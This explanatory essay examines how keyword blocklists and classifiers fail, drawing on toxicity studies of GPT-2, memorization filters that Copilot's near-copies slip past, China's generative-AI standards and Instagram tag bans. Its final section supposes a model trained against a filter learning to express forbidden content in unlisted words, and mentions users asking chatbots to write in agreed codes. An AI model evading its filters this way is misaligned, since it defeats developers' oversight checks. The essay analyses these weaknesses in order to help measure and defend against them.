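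| Method | No opening text | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Higher logits for harmless tokens | 31% | 39% | 80% |
| Training with labels | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Training on harmless texts | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

This experiment comes closer to measuring a class share than most work on verbal tics, because Perspective scores the whole text, whether or not it contains a listed word. The filter reduced the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text by only about a tenth, while further training on harmless texts halved it.

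The results don't show where the remaining toxic text came from. Some continuations may have been offensive without any listed word from the start, and in others an unlisted insult may have replaced a listed one.

Perspective may also make the word filter look better than it was. Gehman and colleagues note that programs like it rely too heavily on swear words, which the filter removes. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time.

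PPLM has the best figures, but it had fewer chances to produce a toxic text because it was tested with ten texts per prompt instead of 25. It took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2, so the researchers also used only a tenth of the prompts. If the published figures count only those ten texts, the 17% for harmless openings could rise to as much as 37% with 25 texts, and the 49% for toxic openings to as much as 81%, the same as for the word filter.

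No method was completely reliable. On 327 prompts, every model in the study produced at least one text with a score of 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts were harmless in themselves but ended partway through a fixed expression, such as "full of". A blocklist can block the usual vulgar ending, but the next most likely word may be almost as rude.

GPT-2 had none of the training that teaches current chat models to decline offensive requests, so these rates don't apply to them. But the filter had little effect because a model trained on people's writing can be insulting without swearing, as people can, and that is true of newer models too.

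Filters for training data have the same weakness. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) used a language model's probabilities for a set of trigger phrases to decide which documents to remove. Models trained on the remaining data had a lower maximum toxicity, again according to Perspective, than models trained on unfiltered or blocklist-filtered data. Somebody still has to write the trigger phrases, but the phrases only need to cover the kinds of harm, not every harmful word.

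### Blocking exact copies leaves near-copies

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including private or copyrighted text. The developer already has these texts and can build the blocklist from them automatically, which is an unusual advantage for a filter.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model continues with another one. For 800 gigabytes of training text, the list took up only 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out rare sequences, which models are less likely to memorise. The filter catches every sequence on the list, but its compact storage format occasionally makes it block others too.

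The researchers tested the filter on models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens from a training text and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. The filter made the continuations less similar to the original on average, especially for passages that occurred many times in the training data. But BLEU, which measures overlapping wording, was still about 60 out of 100 for all model sizes.

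In the worst cases, the model had changed only a few tokens, such as one in every ten, which is enough to pass the filter. The text before a blocked token still resembles the original, so the model can return to the memorised passage right after it. In 0.16% of the samples, the filter made the text noticeably more similar to the original than it would have been unfiltered.

The model also produced many near-copies without the filter. Ippolito and colleagues counted continuations with a BLEU score above 75 and found up to twice as many as when they counted only exact copies. The model may therefore have already been producing some of the near-copies that a developer first notices after switching on the filter. The threshold of 75 is approximate, since the researchers chose it by looking at examples, and readers might not consider every text above it a copy.

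GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked longer exact matches. Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot sometimes produced memorised text with small changes that let it past the filter. This happened even when the prompt was an ordinary passage from a public file and did not ask for changes, so a near-copy can come from the model's probabilities alone.

The researchers expect that if developers try to list every kind of change, new ones will keep getting past the filters. They suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which has long had to recognise paraphrases. Those methods would catch more copies, but they would also make it harder to tell a memorised passage from common knowledge that many people express in similar words.

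### Misses and false alarms

A classifier is a model trained on examples to sort texts into categories, such as toxic and harmless. It can recognise an insult that contains no listed word. It also usually gives a score, so the developer can choose the score at which the software blocks a text, whereas with a simple list the developer can only add or remove entries.

Comparing the two requires measuring two kinds of error on the same texts. The miss rate m is the share of harmful texts that get through, and the false alarm rate a is the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks. If h is the share of all texts that are harmful, the proportion of blocked texts that are in fact harmless is

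$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + (1-m)h}$$

Harmful texts are rare in most services, so even a filter with a low false alarm rate can flag more harmless texts than harmful ones. The following invented figures are for 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Filter | Misses | False alarms | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Harmless share of blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
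| Short list | 60% | 0.1% | 400 | 99 | 20% |
| Long list | 30% | 3% | 700 | 2,970 | 81% |
| Classifier | 15% | 1% | 850 | 990 | 54% |

In this example, the longer list blocks 300 more harmful messages than the shorter one, but also 2,871 more harmless ones. The classifier blocks more harmful messages and fewer harmless ones than the longer list, but whether real classifiers do so depends on the texts and the threshold. We can't tell this from Gehman and colleagues' toxicity rates, because they measure how much toxic text remained, not how much harmless text a method prevented.

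Classifiers also make the kind of errors people associate with word lists. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of statements such as "I'm a gay man" and of African American English. One reason is that the detectors learned to rely on individual words. A classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of abuse has in effect learned an unwritten blocklist, which is hard to correct because it has no entry to delete.

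Instructions that describe the forbidden content, such as Anthropic's rule against drawing known characters whatever the request calls them, can cover cases that nobody thought to put on a list. A model following them will still miss some forbidden requests and refuse some acceptable ones, and a developer can learn how often only by testing it on both kinds of request.

### What broad lists cost

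Veale describes a filter that Coca-Cola used in 2016, a year after internet users tricked the company's Twitter bot into posting passages from *Mein Kampf*. The company's next campaign let customers add text to an animated picture, and the filter checked that text against a long list of banned words. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it refused words including "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco".

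None of the three is offensive, but somebody could use them in an attack on the company or in an ethnic insult. Blocking them keeps out a few such messages along with every harmless message that uses them. Bogost's test doesn't show how many customers this affected, because it covered a dictionary rather than the messages people tried to send.

Even a short list can cause false alarms. WordFilter, the program for Twitter bots that also blocks "Scunthorpe", has about 70 entries, according to Veale's comparison. They include "crazy" and "idiot", so it would reject a remark about crazy weather. Darius Kazemi, who wrote the program, accepted these false alarms because a bot can write another sentence, but a person whose message disappears has more reason to object.

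Some false alarms result from using one list everywhere. Veale mentions Hatebase, a database that sorted offensive terms by region and severity, and surveys conducted for the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom on which words viewers accept at which times of day. A developer could use such sources to fit a list to its audience, although people within a region also disagree about how offensive a word is.

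Companies tend to keep their blocklists secret, because anyone who knows the entries also knows which words to avoid. But this also means that a user whose harmless message was blocked can't find out why or identify the faulty entry.

A blocklist can't catch offence that comes from a combination of harmless words. Another of Kazemi's bots swapped names between newspaper headlines, so all its words came from edited newspapers. It could still produce a headline that mocked transgender people by putting a man's name into a report about a woman's dress. Kazemi solved this with a rule that allowed swaps only between people of the same gender. The rule needed no list of forbidden words, but it also ruled out many harmless jokes.

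Veale considers short lists ineffective and long ones excessive, but he doesn't recommend doing without them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the people who wrote to it and was soon repeating racial slurs, so Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Veale says even a simple filter would have recognised those slurs. Lists work best on words like these, which have hardly any innocent use in such a setting.

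### How China's standard regulates keyword lists

Chinese rules for generative AI specify how large a keyword list should be and how often providers should update it. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China, published the first version in 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The national standard that followed took effect on 1 November 2025.

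| | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the rules for the list | Main text | Appendix "for reference" |
| Total size | At least 10,000 keywords | At least 10,000 keywords |
| Each of 8 risks under "socialist core values" | At least 200 | At least 200 |
| Each of 9 kinds of discrimination | At least 100 | At least 100 |
| Updates | At least weekly | At least weekly |

The eight risks in the first group range from inciting subversion and separatism to promoting violence and pornography. The minimums for all 17 categories add up to 2,500, so providers can choose how to distribute the other 7,500 entries. A library could meet the target with thousands of terms on one political subject and 100 on age discrimination.

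The numbers are recommendations. In the 2024 document, the list "shall" be comprehensive and up to date, but it "should" have 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. TC260 explains that failing a "should" provision doesn't affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 standard moves the numbers to an appendix for reference, but its main text still requires providers to check the output of models on users' devices with keyword lists or similar technology, and to update those lists regularly.

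A related draft standard on training data was stricter in form. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the requirements for keyword libraries are in a normative appendix, so they are part of the binding text.

Both versions of the main standard require classifiers in addition to keyword lists. The keyword list has to cover 17 risks, while the classifiers have to cover all 31 that the standard names. The 14 risks that only the classifiers have to cover include defamation, disclosure of trade secrets and inaccurate medical information. Keywords alone can hardly identify these, since a false statement about a drug may contain the same words as a true one.

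Providers also have to test their models' answers. The 2024 document required three separate checks, by people, by keywords and by a classifier, and at least 90% of the answers had to pass each one. The Standardization Administration of China now calls for a manual check and a technical one, which can combine keywords with classifiers. If a provider used the same list to filter the answers and to check them, the keyword check would find nothing, even if many unlisted wordings had got through. People and classifiers can catch wordings that are missing from the list.

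The thresholds for training data may reflect this problem. In a manual check, 96% of the samples must be free of forbidden content, while a technical check requires 98%. The manual threshold may be lower because people find violations that the software misses, though neither version gives this reason.

The standard also limits mistaken refusals. Models must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health, where a crude keyword filter would be most likely to refuse by mistake.

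A service that only just met both limits could refuse many legitimate questions. If it received 10,000 questions and should refuse 100 of them, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse up to 495, so up to 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. The real share should be lower, because most users' questions are less closely related to the forbidden subjects than the test questions are.

Weekly updates limit the delay between someone thinking of a keyword and the provider adding it to the list. To find new problems, providers must employ monitoring staff whose duties include following national policy and analysing complaints. Complaints arrive after the unwanted text has appeared, so this part of the process is reactive, like the lists of verbal tics. Providers need to update the test questions only once a month, so they may add several rounds of keywords before their tests cover the same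 developments.

### Dated records of Chinese keyword lists

Chinese internet companies kept keyword lists long before they had chatbots. Some of their apps stored the lists on users' devices, so researchers could extract them and see when entries appeared. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tracked the lists of three live-streaming apps, YY, 9158 and Sina Show, for about a year for *Harmonized Histories* (2016). The Open Technology Fund, which supports work on internet freedom, reports a total of 19,464 different keywords between February 2015 and October 2016.

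Citizen Lab found that the companies often added keywords in response to current events. The lists differed between companies, which suggests the authorities didn't supply a central list. Some entries were the names of competitors, so the companies also used the filters to protect their business.

*Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, a 2015 study of four such platforms, gives exact dates for some changes to their blocklists. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding internet censorship, 9158 added the name of Zhou Yongkang, a former senior politician, to one of its lists on 6 May. Prosecutors had charged him with corruption on 3 April, 33 days earlier, though the summary describes the gap as a matter of days. YY was quicker during a dispute over the demolition of churches. It added the titles of Chinese Christian songs and removed them again between 23 and 30 April.

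These dates support the idea that lists follow events, but they aren't evidence of drift. Zhou's indictment created a new subject that the company wanted to keep out of its chats, and his name wasn't a substitute for a banned word. A list can therefore lag even if nobody rewords anything, because new subjects keep coming up.

Other entries look more like responses to rewording. All four platforms blocked respellings of Chinese leaders' names that sound like the originals, so whoever maintained the lists had either seen or expected such spellings. More than 90% of YY's event-related keywords referred to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A decades-old event needs only a few entries if people always call it the same thing, so the large number suggests that the company had seen or expected many ways of referring to it. Researchers would need dated chat messages as well as dated lists to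 show that people switched to new wordings as the company blocked the old ones.

One of the four platforms, GuaGua, didn't download keyword updates at all. According to Lantern's summary of an earlier study, *Whiskey, Weed, and Wukan on the World Wide Web* (2012), the chat program TOM-Skype's list gained protest locations and the names of people in the news, while the list of another chat program, Sina UC, didn't follow events and seemed to be aimed at spam. How quickly a list changes therefore depends partly on what its owner uses it for.

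Later lists were much larger. The South China Morning Post reports that a Citizen Lab study found about 60,000 censorship rules in the search functions of eight platforms, including 8,874 new keyword combinations related to global events. A combination takes effect only when all its words occur together, so it blocks fewer harmless texts than a ban on each word would, but it also misses a text that replaces just one of those words.

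### Spelling variants on Instagram

After Instagram restricted tags that promote eating disorders, users deliberately altered the spellings. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied these variants in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*. Readers who knew the original tags could still recognise the variants, but a filter for the exact string would miss them.

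According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of the study, the variants gave users more content to view and engage with. Posts with these tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

According to the headline of that account, the bans made matters worse, but this comparison can't establish that. People who learn a new spelling may have been more committed or more unwell before the restriction. Their posts would then be darker than average even if the ban had changed nothing except the tags. A better test would follow the same users before and after the restriction, or compare the restricted tags with similar ones that Instagram left alone.

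Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, analysed more than two million Instagram posts from this community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They treat the spellings as a practice that can build solidarity and set members apart from outsiders. If so, a variant that began as a way around a restriction could remain popular as a sign of belonging even after the restriction was lifted.

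The two explanations are compatible. The restriction gave people a reason to start changing the tag (displacement), and the community gave them a reason to continue. The growth over time therefore doesn't show how much of the variation Instagram caused.

The Georgia Tech team suggested measures that don't depend on finding every spelling. Instagram could leave the tags searchable but show links to support organisations on the results page. The search box could also suggest recovery-related terms instead of similar tags. Instagram would still have to recognise the search, but people have less reason to disguise a tag they can still search for. The proposals were untested, and keeping the tags searchable also makes the posts easier to find.

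### How far evidence about people applies to models

The evidence from Instagram applies most directly to filters on user input, because people choose the words in both cases. Someone who types a forbidden request can see that the filter blocked it and try again in other words. Under the 2024 Chinese document, a provider had to take measures such as suspending the service after three violations in a row or five in one day. The 2025 standard lets providers set the number themselves but requires them to announce it. Such limits leave less room for trial and error, but they also make false alarms more harmful, because a user with a harmless question could lose access for rephrasing it a few times.

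The comparison is weaker when a blocklist applies to a model's output and nobody is trying to get around it. If the model's weights, prompts and settings stay the same, its output under a new list follows from probabilities it already had. Ippolito and colleagues' near-copies show that those probabilities can be enough to produce a close variant. But a model has no community that could agree on a new spelling, so its substitutes are more likely to be ordinary words or small errors than a private code.

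This gives developers an advantage that Instagram didn't have. Before releasing a list, they can run the model thousands of times with the list in place and see what the model writes instead. The results stay useful until the model, the prompts or the settings change. A social network can't test how its users will react beforehand, and the users can change their wording again the next day.

A user can ask a chatbot to write in an agreed code, and the output then contains substitutes that the user chose. Models may also have learned such codes from public posts in their training data. A test without hostile users would therefore underestimate how many variants get past the filter after release.

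Training against a filter could produce something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer rewards a model for answering questions about a subject and penalises it only when the answer contains a listed word. Answers that cover the subject in unlisted words would earn the highest reward, so training would make them more frequent. This could happen without the model aiming to avoid the filter, just as a reward that happened to favour goblins was enough to make them more common. A developer can check for such answers by having people or an independent classifier read a sample of those that passed the filter.
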